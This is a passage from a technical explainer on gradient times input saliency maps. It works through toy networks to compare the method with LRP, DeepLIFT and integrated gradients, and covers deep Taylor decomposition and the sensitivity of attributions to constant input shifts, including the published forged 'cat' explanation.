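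They also complained that the pictures stretch every map to the same range of colours, which hides how large the scores are. In their examples, the sum of the integrated gradients scores shrank towards zero as they randomised the network, because the score for the digit's class also fell. This check is weaker for gradient times input, because its scores needn't sum to the output in a network with biases.

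### What is left of the dispute

The two sides disagree more about which numbers matter than about the numbers themselves. Adebayo and colleagues wrote their fuller paper partly to address the reply, and it gives correlations with and without signs. For Inception v3, the signed correlations of gradient times input, integrated gradients and the plain gradient follow the same curve. By this measure, gradient times input is as sensitive to the weights as the gradient, which passed the test. Its scores therefore do depend on what the network has learned.

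The claim about appearance is better supported. Shared zeros explain the near-perfect correlations on MNIST, but they can't explain why the junco stayed visible, because photographs contain few pixels of exactly zero. The graded effect of pixel values is the likelier cause, and the figure of 0.424 shows that this effect is substantial even among the non-black pixels of a digit. Sundararajan and Taly accept part of this, noting that people use the pictures rather than the numbers and that careless pictures can lose information in the scores.

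A signed correlation of zero is only weak evidence that a method is good, since multiplying the image by random numbers of either sign would also produce it. It shows that the scores change when the weights change, but not that the trained network's scores are right.

Assessments of gradient times input still vary with the measure. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey lists the method as passing the randomisation test, meaning that the attribution changes substantially. In 2025, Taimeskhanov and Garreau cited its tendency to behave like an edge detector as a known problem. Both descriptions are fair, because the first fits the signed scores and the second fits how the map looks.

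A sharp outline in a map of gradient times input therefore comes from the image, and would probably appear even if the network had learned nothing. The signs of the scores and their differences within the outline are evidence about the network. Separate colours for positive and negative scores make these easier to see, and so does printing the gradient map next to the product, as Smilkov and colleagues did. Multiplying the image by random numbers would also show how much sharpness to expect from the image alone.

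### Dark objects

The multiplication can also hide the object the network recognised. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly identifies a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, every pixel of the ball scores zero, so the map can never highlight the ball.

The six-pixel row shows how complete the loss can be. Reverse its colours, so that a black object lies on a white background and the row reads (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1). A neuron could detect the object by computing

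$$f(x) = \max(0,\ 2 - x_3 - x_4),$$

which returns 2 for this row. Lightening either pixel of the object would lower the output, so both of their derivatives are −1. But their values are 0, and the other four pixels have no effect on the neuron, so all six scores are zero. The scores are even complete. An entirely black row also gives an output of 2, so there is no difference between the input and the baseline for the scores to explain.

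The object still scores zero if the neuron has no bias. Such a neuron would have to compare the object with its surroundings, for instance by computing $\max(0,\ x_2 + x_5 - x_3 - x_4)$, which also returns 2. The two white pixels next to the object then score 1 each. The map again has crisp edges, but someone relying on it would conclude that the network had used only the background.

The same difficulty arises when the evidence is the absence of something. Ancona and colleagues observe that the empty middle of a handwritten 0 can be a good clue that the digit is a 0. If the background has the value 0, neither gradient times input nor integrated gradients with a black baseline can give that empty space any credit. Many image classifiers preprocess their pixels, which can assign zero to some other colour, and then objects of that colour get no credit instead.

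## Equivalence with relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients

Some attribution methods start from different ideas but give the same scores as gradient times input. The best-known is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. LRP distributes the network's output backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Its definition contains no gradients, but in a ReLU network its simplest version gives each feature its value times its gradient. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients also give these scores if the network has no biases and their baseline is zero. With biases, their scores usually differ from gradient times input, and the toy network is small enough to show by how much.

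### The basic rule

LRP assigns each unit a relevance, which is its part of the output. The relevance of the output unit is the output itself. Each unit then passes its relevance back to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its weighted sum. Unit $j$ contributes $a_j w_{jk}$ to unit $k$, whose total is $z_k = \sum_{j} a_{j} w_{jk} + b_k$. The relevance of unit $j$ is therefore

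$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k .$$

The small number $\varepsilon$, the stabiliser, stops the fraction from becoming enormous when $z_k$ is close to zero. Researchers call this rule ε-LRP, or LRP-0 when $\varepsilon$ is zero. In the version above, the bias is part of the denominator and takes a share of the relevance like any other input. Other versions leave it out. (The formula in the main text of Ancona and colleagues puts the bias inside the sum over incoming units, which would count it once per unit. Their proof counts it once.)

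The toy network outputs $2h_1 + 3h_2$, where $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. At the input (3, 1), each hidden neuron contributes 6 to the output of 12, so each has a relevance of 6.

The total of $h_1$ is 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, so its relevance of 6 splits into 6 for $x_1$, 2 for $x_2$ and −2 for the bias. The total of $h_2$ is 3 − 1 = 2, so its relevance splits into 9 for $x_1$ and −3 for $x_2$. In total, $x_1$ gets 15 and $x_2$ gets −1, the same as with gradient times input.

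### How the activations cancel

Shrikumar and colleagues showed that this happens in any ReLU network. Set $\varepsilon$ to zero and consider an active neuron $k$. The ReLU leaves a positive total unchanged, so $z_k$ equals the neuron's activation $a_k$, and the rule becomes

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{a_k}\,R_k .$$

The relevance of $k$ came from the units $l$ in the layer above by the same rule:

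$$R_k = \sum_l \frac{a_k w_{kl}}{a_l}\,R_l .$$

Putting the second formula into the first gives

$$R_j = \sum_k \sum_l \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{a_k}\cdot\frac{a_k w_{kl}}{a_l}\,R_l = a_j \sum_k \sum_l \frac{w_{jk}\, w_{kl}}{a_l}\,R_l .$$

The activation $a_k$ appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels. An inactive neuron has zero activation, so it receives no relevance from the layer above, passes none back, and drops out of the sums.

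Repeating the substitution up to the output removes every hidden activation. The last denominator is the output, which cancels with the output unit's relevance because the two are equal. The relevance of unit $j$ is then $a_j$ times the sum, over all paths from $j$ to the output through active neurons, of the product of the weights along each path. By the chain rule, that sum is the derivative of the output with respect to $a_j$, because the ReLU's derivative is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. For an input feature, $a_j$ is $x_j$, so the relevance is gradient times input.

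In the toy network, the activation of $h_1$ cancels when $h_1$ passes its relevance to $x_2$. The relevance of $h_1$ is 2 × 3, its weight times its activation. $x_2$ receives 1/3 of it, the contribution of $x_2$ divided by the same activation. The product is 2 × 1, the weight times the feature's value.

The equivalence also holds for max pooling. LRP sends all the relevance of a pooling unit to the input with the largest value, and the derivative of the maximum is 1 for that input and 0 for the others.

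Gradient times input gives the exact limit of ε-LRP as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, and it needs no stabiliser because it involves no division.

### When the equivalence holds

The proof uses four conditions:

- All layers consist of weighted sums, ReLUs or max pooling, and LRP applies the basic rule at every one of them.
- The denominators include the biases. Otherwise the denominator of an active neuron isn't its activation, and nothing cancels.
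- The stabiliser is vanishingly small. With $\varepsilon = 1$ at every unit of the toy network, the scores shrink from 15 and −1 to about 9.7 and −0.5.
- LRP starts from the score before the final softmax or sigmoid. A sigmoid returns 0.5 for a total of 0, so starting from the probability would leave a relevance that doesn't cancel against the last denominator.

Shrikumar and colleagues state the activation condition as "piecewise linear", which is slightly too loose. Each linear piece must also lie on a line through the origin, as the two pieces of the ReLU do. A ReLU capped at 6 is piecewise linear, but for a total of 8 its derivative is 0 while the ratio of its output to its total is 6/8, so LRP gives the neuron's inputs credit and gradient times input gives them none.

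*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) proves that LRP-0 equals gradient times input in networks of ReLU and max-pooling units, which include the image classifier VGG-16. The equivalence fails in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer classifier whose hidden values can be negative. Where it holds, LRP-0 scores can jump when a neuron switches on or off, because the gradient does. On VGG-16, noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the LRP-0 map by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules tested.

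Where the conditions for equivalence hold, comparing an LRP-0 map with a gradient times input map tests the software but not the explanation, because both maps come from the same calculation. Adding a constant to every input also affects both methods in the same way.

### A different slope at each nonlinearity

Ancona and colleagues found a form that covers LRP and DeepLIFT together. The ordinary derivative of the output with respect to a feature is a sum over paths, where each path contributes the product of its weights and of the slopes of the nonlinearities it passes through. They keep this sum but allow a different slope $g$ in place of the derivative:

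$$\frac{\partial^g f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{p}\Big(\prod w_p \prod g(z)_p\Big).$$

Here $p$ runs over the paths from feature $i$ to the output, $\varphi$ is the nonlinearity, $z$ is a neuron's total input, $\bar{x}$ is the baseline, and $\bar z$ is the neuron's total input at the baseline. The methods differ as follows.

| Method | Slope at each nonlinearity | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $\varphi'(z)$ | $x_i$ |
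| ε-LRP, with a negligible stabiliser | $\varphi(z)/z$ | $x_i$ |
| DeepLIFT | $\dfrac{\varphi(z) - \varphi(\bar z)}{z - \bar z}$ | $x_i - \bar x_i$ |

Their proof for LRP repeats the cancellation without assuming a ReLU. The relevance of a neuron contains its activation $\varphi(z)$, and the next step back divides by its total $z$, so a factor of $\varphi(z)/z$ remains at each neuron. For a ReLU, this factor is $z/z = 1$ when $z$ is positive and $0/z = 0$ when it is negative. Both values equal the derivative, so ε-LRP equals gradient times input when ReLUs are the only nonlinearities, which is the first half of their Proposition 3. This form also lets LRP be implemented in a few lines of code, by replacing the derivative of the activation function with $\varphi(z)/z$ in an ordinary backward pass.

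Other activation functions behave differently. Tanh is an S-shaped curve through the origin, the sigmoid is a similar curve that runs from 0 to 1, and softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU.

| Activation | Derivative at $z = 0.01$ | $\varphi(z)/z$ at $z = 0.01$ | Derivative at $z = 2$ | $\varphi(z)/z$ at $z = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tanh | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
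| Sigmoid | 0.25 | 50.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Softplus | 0.50 | 69.8 | 0.88 | 1.06 |

The sigmoid returns 0.5 and softplus about 0.69 when the total is zero. Dividing these numbers by a tiny total gives a huge slope, and the slope changes sign when the total does. Ancona and colleagues trained networks with all four activations on handwritten digits. With the sigmoid and softplus, ε-LRP concentrated its scores on a few pixels and failed to produce meaningful maps. They suspect the huge slopes are the reason.

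Tanh passes through the origin, so the ratio of its output to its input approaches 1 near zero and never exceeds it. LRP-0 is therefore well behaved for a tanh network and doesn't explode, although *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) groups tanh with the sigmoid as a source of trouble. LRP-0 still differs from gradient times input here, because it uses this ratio in place of the derivative, and at a total input of 2 the ratio is about seven times the derivative.

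### DeepLIFT and integrated gradients

DeepLIFT runs a baseline input through the network and records every activation. It then shares out the difference $f(x) - f(\bar x)$ backwards, in proportion to how much each unit's contribution changed between the baseline and the actual input:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk} - \bar a_j w_{jk}}{z_k - \bar z_k}\,R_k .$$

Both $z_k$ and $\bar z_k$ contain the bias, so it cancels in the denominator and there is no need to decide whether to include it. This is the Rescale rule, which Ancona and colleagues analysed. Their results don't cover RevealCancel, a rule added in a later version of DeepLIFT.

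Using differences also lets DeepLIFT credit a neuron whose gradient is zero. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example with two inputs of −1 and a baseline of zero. The output is 0.1, compared with 0.5 at the baseline, because the inputs switch off a neuron that is active at the baseline. Both gradients are zero, so both gradient times input scores are zero. DeepLIFT divides the change of −0.4 into −0.13 for one input and −0.27 for the other.

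Integrated gradients uses the ordinary gradient, averaged between the baseline and the input:

$$R_i = (x_i - \bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar x + \alpha\,(x - \bar x)\big)\,d\alpha .$$

In the toy network with a baseline of zero, the total of $h_1$ rises from −1 to 3 while its activation rises from 0 to 3. DeepLIFT therefore uses a slope of 3/4 for $h_1$ and of 1 for $h_2$, whose total starts from zero. The modified gradient is 2 × 3/4 + 3 = 4.5 for $x_1$ and 2 × 3/4 − 3 = −1.5 for $x_2$. Multiplying by the inputs gives attributions of 13.5 and −1.5.

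Integrated gradients gives the same numbers by averaging gradients along the line from zero to (3, 1). On this line, $h_1$ is inactive for the first quarter and active for the rest, so its average slope is also 3/4.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 15 | −1 | 14 |
| LRP-0, bias in the denominators | 15 | −1 | 14 |
| LRP-0, bias left out | 13.5 | −1.5 | 12 |
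| DeepLIFT, baseline zero | 13.5 | −1.5 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline zero | 13.5 | −1.5 | 12 |

*Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on these methods, describes DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as equivalent to gradient times input without adding any conditions, but the table is a counterexample. According to the other half of Proposition 3, ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero if the network has no biases and every activation function maps 0 to 0. Each $\bar z$ and each $\varphi(\bar z)$ is then zero, so DeepLIFT's difference quotient reduces to $\varphi(z)/z$. Tanh maps 0 to 0, so in a tanh network without biases LRP and DeepLIFT agree with each other but not with gradient times input.

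If the bias-free network uses only ReLUs, all the methods in the table agree, because no neuron switches on or off between zero and the input. This is why gradient times input and integrated gradients almost matched in Hesse and colleagues' bias-free classifiers.

The last three rows of the table agree, even though the network has a bias, partly because of the example chosen. If the bias of $h_1$ were +1 instead of −1, the output would be 16 at the input and 2 at the baseline. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients would both give (15, −1), which sums to the difference of 14. LRP-0 without the bias would give (16.5, −0.5), which sums to 16, because LRP distributes the whole output rather than the change from a baseline.

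DeepLIFT and integrated gradients also part ways once a network has more layers. Take

$$f = \max\big(0,\ \max(0, x_1 - 1) + \max(0, x_2) - 1\big)$$

at the input (3, 1), where the output is 2. DeepLIFT uses a slope of 2/3 at the hidden neuron with the bias and another 2/3 at the outer one, and gives 1.33 and 0.67. On the straight line from zero, the outer neuron switches on only at the halfway point, so integrated gradients gives 1.5 and 0.5. Both sum to 2. Gradient times input gives 3 and 1, twice the output. DeepLIFT's product of average slopes only approximates the average slope of the whole function, although Ancona and colleagues found the approximation good in most of their experiments, especially for simple models. DeepLIFT also needs only one backward pass.

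The approximation fails for networks that multiply activations, such as recurrent networks with gates. Ancona and colleagues give the example $\max(0, x_1 - 1)\cdot\max(0, x_2)$, which equals 2 at (3, 1). The modified gradient gives each feature a score of 2, for a sum of 4. The 2016 DeepLIFT paper contains a separate rule for products that halves the credit for the joint change, so each feature scores 1 and the sum is correct. The simplified form in the table of slopes therefore fails on this example, but not every version of DeepLIFT does. Transformers multiply activations throughout, so researchers have had to design special LRP rules for them.

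### What happens to the bias's share

Shrikumar and colleagues remark that the bias must be counted in the denominators for LRP to conserve relevance, meaning that none is lost or created on the way back. In the toy network, counting it this way conserves the total of 12 only if we add the bias's relevance of −2 to the features' 14.

Leaving the bias out makes the features' shares of each neuron add up to one, so their scores sum to exactly 12. If conservation means that the features alone account for the output, it holds when the bias is omitted and usually fails when the bias is counted. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, a chapter by Samek, Arras and colleagues, some of whom developed LRP, writes the property with an "approximately equal" sign and gives biases as a reason.

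Omitting the bias has a drawback too, because it can inflate the scores. Consider an active neuron whose two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9 and whose bias is 2. Its activation is 2.1, but without the bias the denominator is only 0.1. If the neuron's relevance is 2.1, its inputs receive 63 and −60.9. These scores sum to the correct total but are useless as a measure of how much either input mattered. If the bias is included, the inputs receive 3 and −2.9, and the bias receives 2.

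### Rules that favour positive contributions

LRP is a family of rules, and Higgs and colleagues note that a user should justify the choice for each layer. Many popular choices aren't equivalent to gradient times input. The $z^+$ rule ignores negative contributions:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_{j'} (a_{j'} w_{j'k})^+}\,R_k ,$$

where the superscript + replaces a negative number by zero. The more general αβ rule splits positive and negative contributions separately, gives the positive ones a weight of α and the negative ones a weight of β, and requires α − β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0 it is the $z^+$ rule.

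In the toy network, the $z^+$ rule splits the relevance of $h_1$ into 4.5 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$. It gives all 6 of $h_2$ to $x_1$, because $x_2$ only lowers $h_2$. The scores are 10.5 and 1.5, which sum to the output of 12. But $x_2$ now has a positive score, even though removing it would raise the output to 13.

The attraction of such rules is that their maps are less noisy and more stable. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that in networks of ReLU and max-pooling units the $z^+$ rule stays continuous when a ReLU switches, where LRP-0 jumps. (Both can jump when a different input wins a max-pooling unit.)

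The same rules have a serious defect, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) explain mathematically in *When Explanations Lie*. Each step back through a layer multiplies the list of relevances by a matrix, and under the $z^+$ rule no entry of that matrix is negative. Under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices tends toward a matrix whose columns all point in the same direction. Suppose that at every layer one unit sends 70% of its relevance to the first of two units below and 30% to the second, while its neighbour sends 40% and 60%. After four layers, relevance that started in the first unit is split 57.5% to 42.5% and relevance that started in its neighbour is split 56.7% to 43.3%, so the starting point hardly affects the result.

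The last layers and the choice of class affect the map through the starting point. If the starting point doesn't matter, maps for different classes differ only in overall scale, and rescaling them for display removes that difference. Sixt and colleagues computed maps on VGG-16 with α = 1 and β = 0 for a single photograph, once to explain "Persian cat" and once to explain "King Charles spaniel", and the two maps were almost identical.

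They measured the effect by putting random relevances into a hidden layer, passing them back and comparing the results. They used five random vectors for each of 200 images, in networks that included VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Every modified backward method they analysed converged towards a single pattern except DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When they removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. They count LRP-0 as a gradient method, not a modified one, because it is gradient times input, and its scores don't converge. The αβ rule converged with the common setting α = 2 and β = 1. With much larger values it stopped converging, but the maps were rather noisy.

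Allowing negative contributions makes LRP scores depend on the whole network, but it also brings back the noise that the positive rules were meant to suppress. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers, whose units see only small patches, so the defect may be milder there than in fully connected layers. Some practitioners apply $z^+$ to the convolutional layers and LRP-0 to the fully connected layers near the output, and the maps then change with the class. However, Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that such maps remain insensitive to the later convolutional layers. The fully connected layers can only brighten or dim the cells of a coarse grid, perhaps 8 by 8, over an otherwise fixed pattern.

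### Deep Taylor decomposition

The standard theoretical defence of the LRP rules is deep Taylor decomposition. Gradient times input is a first-order Taylor estimate for the whole network, with zero as the reference point. Samek and colleagues think this works badly for deep networks, even when the scores sum to the output. The zero reference is usually far from the input, which in their view causes spurious negative scores, and the gradient of a deep network is noisy. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands each layer's relevance separately, around reference points chosen for that layer, called root points. Different root points lead to different LRP rules. The basic rule corresponds to a root of zero, and $z^+$ to a root found by moving from the layer's input in a direction that involves only positive weights.

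Sixt and Landgraf asked what this layer-by-layer expansion adds. They proved that if the root points are locally constant, meaning that they don't move when the layer's input changes slightly, then the scores for a ReLU network are

$$R_i = (x_i - \tilde x_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

plus a constant, the relevance at the root $\tilde x$. With a root of zero and no relevance there, this is gradient times input. Expanding every layer has then gained nothing over multiplying the ordinary gradient by a difference, and the result is no more stable than the gradient.

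If the root points do move with the layer's input, the formula gains an extra term that depends on how they move. The theory hardly restricts this term, so a suitable choice of root points can produce any scores at all. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory therefore can't justify one explanation over another. A particular rule could still perform well in tests.

The usual rules also violate the theory's assumption that the root lies in the same linear region as the input, so that no neuron switches between them. In the toy network, a root of zero already breaks this assumption for the input (3, 1). Sixt and Landgraf checked 1,000 random inputs to a small untrained network with three layers. For one common rule, only 38.7% of the roots had the same gradient as the input, which is necessary but not sufficient for being in the same region. In 13.85% of the cases the root had the same output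 as the input, which left no difference to explain. Even one small network is enough to refute a general guarantee, and deeper networks have many more and smaller regions.

Sixt and Landgraf also disputed a 2022 study that claimed explanations based on the theory avoid the insensitivity to later layers. For a model that answers questions about pictures, the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0 produced maps that looked the same for the right answer, for a wrong answer and for a different question. They quote a guide by LRP's developers that advises users to "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". An explanation can be easy to understand and still not depend on the answer it is meant to explain, though the advice may be sensible for choosing a display.

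## What a constant input shift does to the scores

A gradient times input map can change even when the network's answer and every neuron's activation stay the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, produced such changes by adding a constant to every input, a common step in data preparation. They proposed input invariance as a requirement for attribution methods, meaning that an input shift should leave the attribution unchanged.

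### Moving the zero point

Suppose that someone re-encodes a set of images so that pixel values run from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. Every input $x$ becomes $u = x + m$, where $m$ is a list of constants, one per feature, and is the same for every image. In this case, every entry of $m$ is −1. A network trained on the old values would misread the new ones, but changing the biases of its first layer is enough to repair it. A neuron in that layer computes the total $w \cdot x + b$, where $w \cdot x$ is the sum of each input times its weight. If its bias becomes $b - w \cdot m$, the total for the new input is

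$$w \cdot u + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + w \cdot m + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b .$$

This equals the original total, so the neuron's activation and the outputs of all later layers stay the same. The gradient also stays the same, because it depends only on the weights and on which neurons are active, and neither has changed.

In gradient times input, however, the gradient now multiplies $u$ instead of $x$. The new score of feature $i$ is

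$$(x_i + m_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = R_i + m_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

where $R_i$ is the old score. Each score therefore changes by exactly the shift times the gradient. A feature with a zero gradient keeps its score of zero, and the features to which the output is most sensitive move furthest for a given shift.

The argument doesn't depend on layers or biases. For any model $f_1$, define a second model by

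$$f_2(u) = f_1(u - m).$$

The second model subtracts the shift from its input and then runs the first model, $f_1$. By the chain rule, its gradient at the shifted input $u$ equals the gradient of $f_1$ at the original input $x$, so the formula for the change in the scores holds for any differentiable model. Changing the biases is one way to build the subtraction into the first layer.

The bias version works for every $m$ when the first layer is fully connected, because each neuron has its own bias. A convolutional layer uses the same bias for a filter at every position in the image. That is enough for a uniform shift, since $w \cdot m$ is the same everywhere, except at the borders if the layer pads the image with unshifted zeros. A patterned shift generally needs a different correction at each position, which a shared bias can't provide, so the subtraction has to remain a separate step before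 the network.

Sundararajan and colleagues had already proposed implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs receive equal attributions. Gradient times input meets this requirement because its formula uses only the function and its derivatives. The requirement does not apply to the shifted pair, because those two networks agree only when each receives the image in its own encoding. They would usually disagree if both received the same numbers.

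### The toy network under two shifts

The toy network has two hidden neurons, $h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and $h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2)$, and returns $2h_1 + 3h_2$. Shifting both inputs by −1 turns (3, 1) into (2, 0). The bias of $h_1$ changes from −1 to −1 − (−1 − 1) = 1. The bias of $h_2$ stays at 0, because its weights of 1 and −1 cancel the shift. The table also shows a shift of −4.

| | No shift | Shift of −1 | Shift of −4 |
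|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | (−1, −3) |
| Bias of $h_1$ | −1 | 1 | 7 |
| Output | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gradient | (5, −1) | (5, −1) | (5, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (15, −1) | (10, 0) | (−5, 3) |
| Sum of the scores | 14 | 10 | −2 |
| Bias term | −2 | 2 | 14 |

After the shift of −1, the score of $x_2$ is 0 because its new value is 0. After the shift of −4, both signs flip. A reader would conclude from the new scores that $x_1$ lowered the output and $x_2$ raised it, and from the old scores the reverse, although the output is 12 in both cases. The signs flip because zero in the new encoding corresponds to (4, 4) in the old one, and both features of this input are below 4.

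The last two rows add up to 12 in every column, as they must under the full gradient of Srinivas and Fleuret. The shift moves credit between the features and the biases, and gradient times input includes only the features' part.

Shifts also stop a bias-free network's scores from adding up to its output. Without the −1 in $h_1$, the toy network's scores add up to its output of 14. After a shift of −1, the network needs a bias of 2 in $h_1$ to keep returning 14, so it is no longer bias-free. Its scores are then 10 and 0, which add up to 4 less than the output. The networks that Hesse and colleagues trained without biases give scores that add up to the output only in the input encoding they were built for.

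### Two encodings of the same digits

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. The network they describe is fully connected, with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons, although they call it convolutional. Its first-layer biases can therefore offset any constant input shift. After ten passes through the training data, it classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. They then built a second network, without further training, by adjusting the first-layer biases for a shift of −1. Its accuracy was also 98.3%, as follows from the algebra.

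In the first encoding, the strokes of a digit are close to 1 and the background is 0, so only the strokes can have nonzero scores. In the second, the strokes are close to 0 and the background is −1, so the strokes' scores are close to 0 and the background can have large ones. The same change occurs in the six-pixel row from the discussion of sharpness, which has a white object two pixels wide on black. With the gradients of set A, its scores are as follows.

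| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Values from −1 to 0 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

No pixel has a nonzero score in both rows. The first row shows a clean outline of the object and the second shows a hole in its place, and both patterns come from the encoding. Subtracting the second row from the first gives the gradients, because the shift was −1 for every pixel.

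Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so the shift introduces nonzero scores across most of the image. It also changes which pixels always score zero, from black to white. The empty middle of a handwritten 0 always scores zero in the usual encoding but can have a nonzero score in the shifted one.

### Which maps changed

The team computed maps for both networks with several methods and compared them by eye. Two of the methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, came from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. PatternNet is designed to find the part of the input that makes neurons respond, using patterns estimated from the training data. PatternAttribution uses the same patterns to choose root points for deep Taylor decomposition. The team also ran SmoothGrad on top of each method and tried a second shift, a checkerboard image added to every digit.

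| Method | Uniform shift | Uniform shift, with SmoothGrad | Checkerboard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Same | Same | Not shown |
| Guided backpropagation | Same | Same | Not shown |
| PatternNet | Same | Same | Not shown |
| Gradient times input | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| LRP, basic rule | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Integrated gradients from zero | Changed | Changed | Changed |
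| Integrated gradients from a black image | Same | Same | Changed |
| PatternAttribution | Same | Same | Same |

The three methods without a checkerboard result would also pass that test. The gradient is the same under any constant shift, and so are the weights and activations, which are all that guided backpropagation uses. PatternNet also uses patterns that depend on how the data vary, which a constant shift doesn't affect.

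SmoothGrad can't fix a method that is sensitive to the input shift. The network for shifted inputs responds to a noisy shifted image just as the original network responds to the original image with the same noise, so the averaged gradient is the same for both networks. Multiplying by the shifted input then changes the scores by the shift times the averaged gradient, whereas plain gradient times input changes them by the shift times the ordinary gradient.

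When basic LRP is equivalent to gradient times input, it fails for the same reason. The formula that Kindermans and colleagues print leaves the bias out of the denominator, so it gives different scores, but it fails too. In the toy network, its scores are (13.5, −1.5) without a shift, (12, 0) after a shift of −1 and (−1.5, 13.5) after a shift of −4. The largest shift swaps the two features' scores. The scores sum to 12 in all three cases, so a conservation check would not detect the failure.

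### A baseline that moves with the data

Integrated gradients from zero gives (13.5, −1.5) for the unshifted toy network, (10, 0) after the shift of −1 and (−5, 3) after the shift of −4. All three pairs are complete, because their sums of 12, 10 and −2 equal the output of 12 minus each network's output for an input of zeros, which is 0, 2 and 14 respectively. However, the zero baseline represents a different original input in each case.

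The black-image version avoids this under a uniform shift because the team filled the baseline image with the smallest pixel value in the dataset after any shift. That value is 0 in the first encoding and −1 in the second, so the difference between the image and the baseline doesn't change. The gradients along the path between them don't change either. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists a related requirement, affine scale invariance, under which the scores must stay the same if someone shifts or stretches the input and the baseline together and adjusts the model to match.

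A black-image baseline does not cancel the checkerboard shift because it uses a single minimum pixel value for the whole dataset. Suppose the pattern adds 0.5 to every pixel on a light square and nothing to the rest. The smallest value is still 0, so the baseline does not change, but half of the pixels are now 0.5 further from it. The squares then appear in the map wherever the averaged gradient is not zero. A baseline made of each pixel's own minimum would change with the pattern, because each minimum would move by that pixel's shift.

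Neither shift visibly changed PatternAttribution's maps. For a linear neuron, the pattern comes from the covariance between the neuron's inputs and its output, which measures how they vary together, and adding a constant to the inputs doesn't change it. For ReLU neurons, the explanation is less clear than Kindermans and colleagues suggest. Their printed formula multiplies an average over the cases where the neuron is active by an average over all cases. That product doesn't cancel a shift exactly, but a covariance over the active cases alone would. Since their maps looked identical, their software may have used something closer to that covariance.

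### A cat as the reason for a digit

If a shift changes each score by a known amount, someone can choose the shift to produce a particular map. Let $\hat{s}$ be the desired map for one chosen image $x$. The shifted score of pixel $i$ is $(x_i + m_i)$ times the gradient, so setting it equal to $\hat{s}_i$ and solving for the shift gives

$$m_i = \frac{\hat{s}_i}{\partial f / \partial x_i} - x_i .$$

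In the toy network, suppose someone wants $x_2$ to get all the credit, with scores of (0, 12). The formula gives a shift of 0/5 − 3 = −3 for $x_1$ and 12/(−1) − 1 = −13 for $x_2$. The input becomes (0, −12), and the biases become 15 for $h_1$ and −10 for $h_2$. The neurons still return 3 and 2, and the output is still 12. The scores are now 0 and 12, which add up to the output but give $x_1$ no credit, although setting $x_1$ to zero in the original network reduces the output to zero.

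Kindermans and colleagues did this with a hand-drawn picture of a cat as the target map for an MNIST digit. They limited every entry of the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The limit weakens the forgery in a way that the formula makes easy to follow:

- A black pixel inside the drawing needs a shift of the target score divided by the gradient. Where that is too large, the limit cuts it to 0.3 in size, and the pixel scores 0.3 times the size of its gradient. The score keeps the sign of the target, but some parts of the cat come out fainter than others.
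- A white pixel outside the drawing needs a shift of −1 to lose its score. It gets only −0.3, so it keeps 70% of the score it had.

The map therefore mixes the cat with what remains of the digit. The team reports that without the limit, the map would have shown only the cat.

The cat was visible in the maps of gradient times input, basic LRP, and integrated gradients from both baselines. The recipe is designed only for gradient times input, but the cat also appears in the other methods' maps because they too multiply by a term that contains the shifted pixel value. PatternAttribution's map again didn't change.

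The forged map is exact for only one image, because the shift must be the same for every digit but the gradient differs from digit to digit. For another image, a pixel of the drawing scores the shift times that image's gradient, so its score turns negative wherever the gradient has the opposite sign. Forging convincing explanations for a whole dataset would take a subtler method. The forger would also need control over both the preprocessing and the model. Kindermans and colleagues expect a person to notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but they doubt that anyone would catch a similar manipulation in an audio or language model, where people can't check the map by eye.

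### How far the evidence goes

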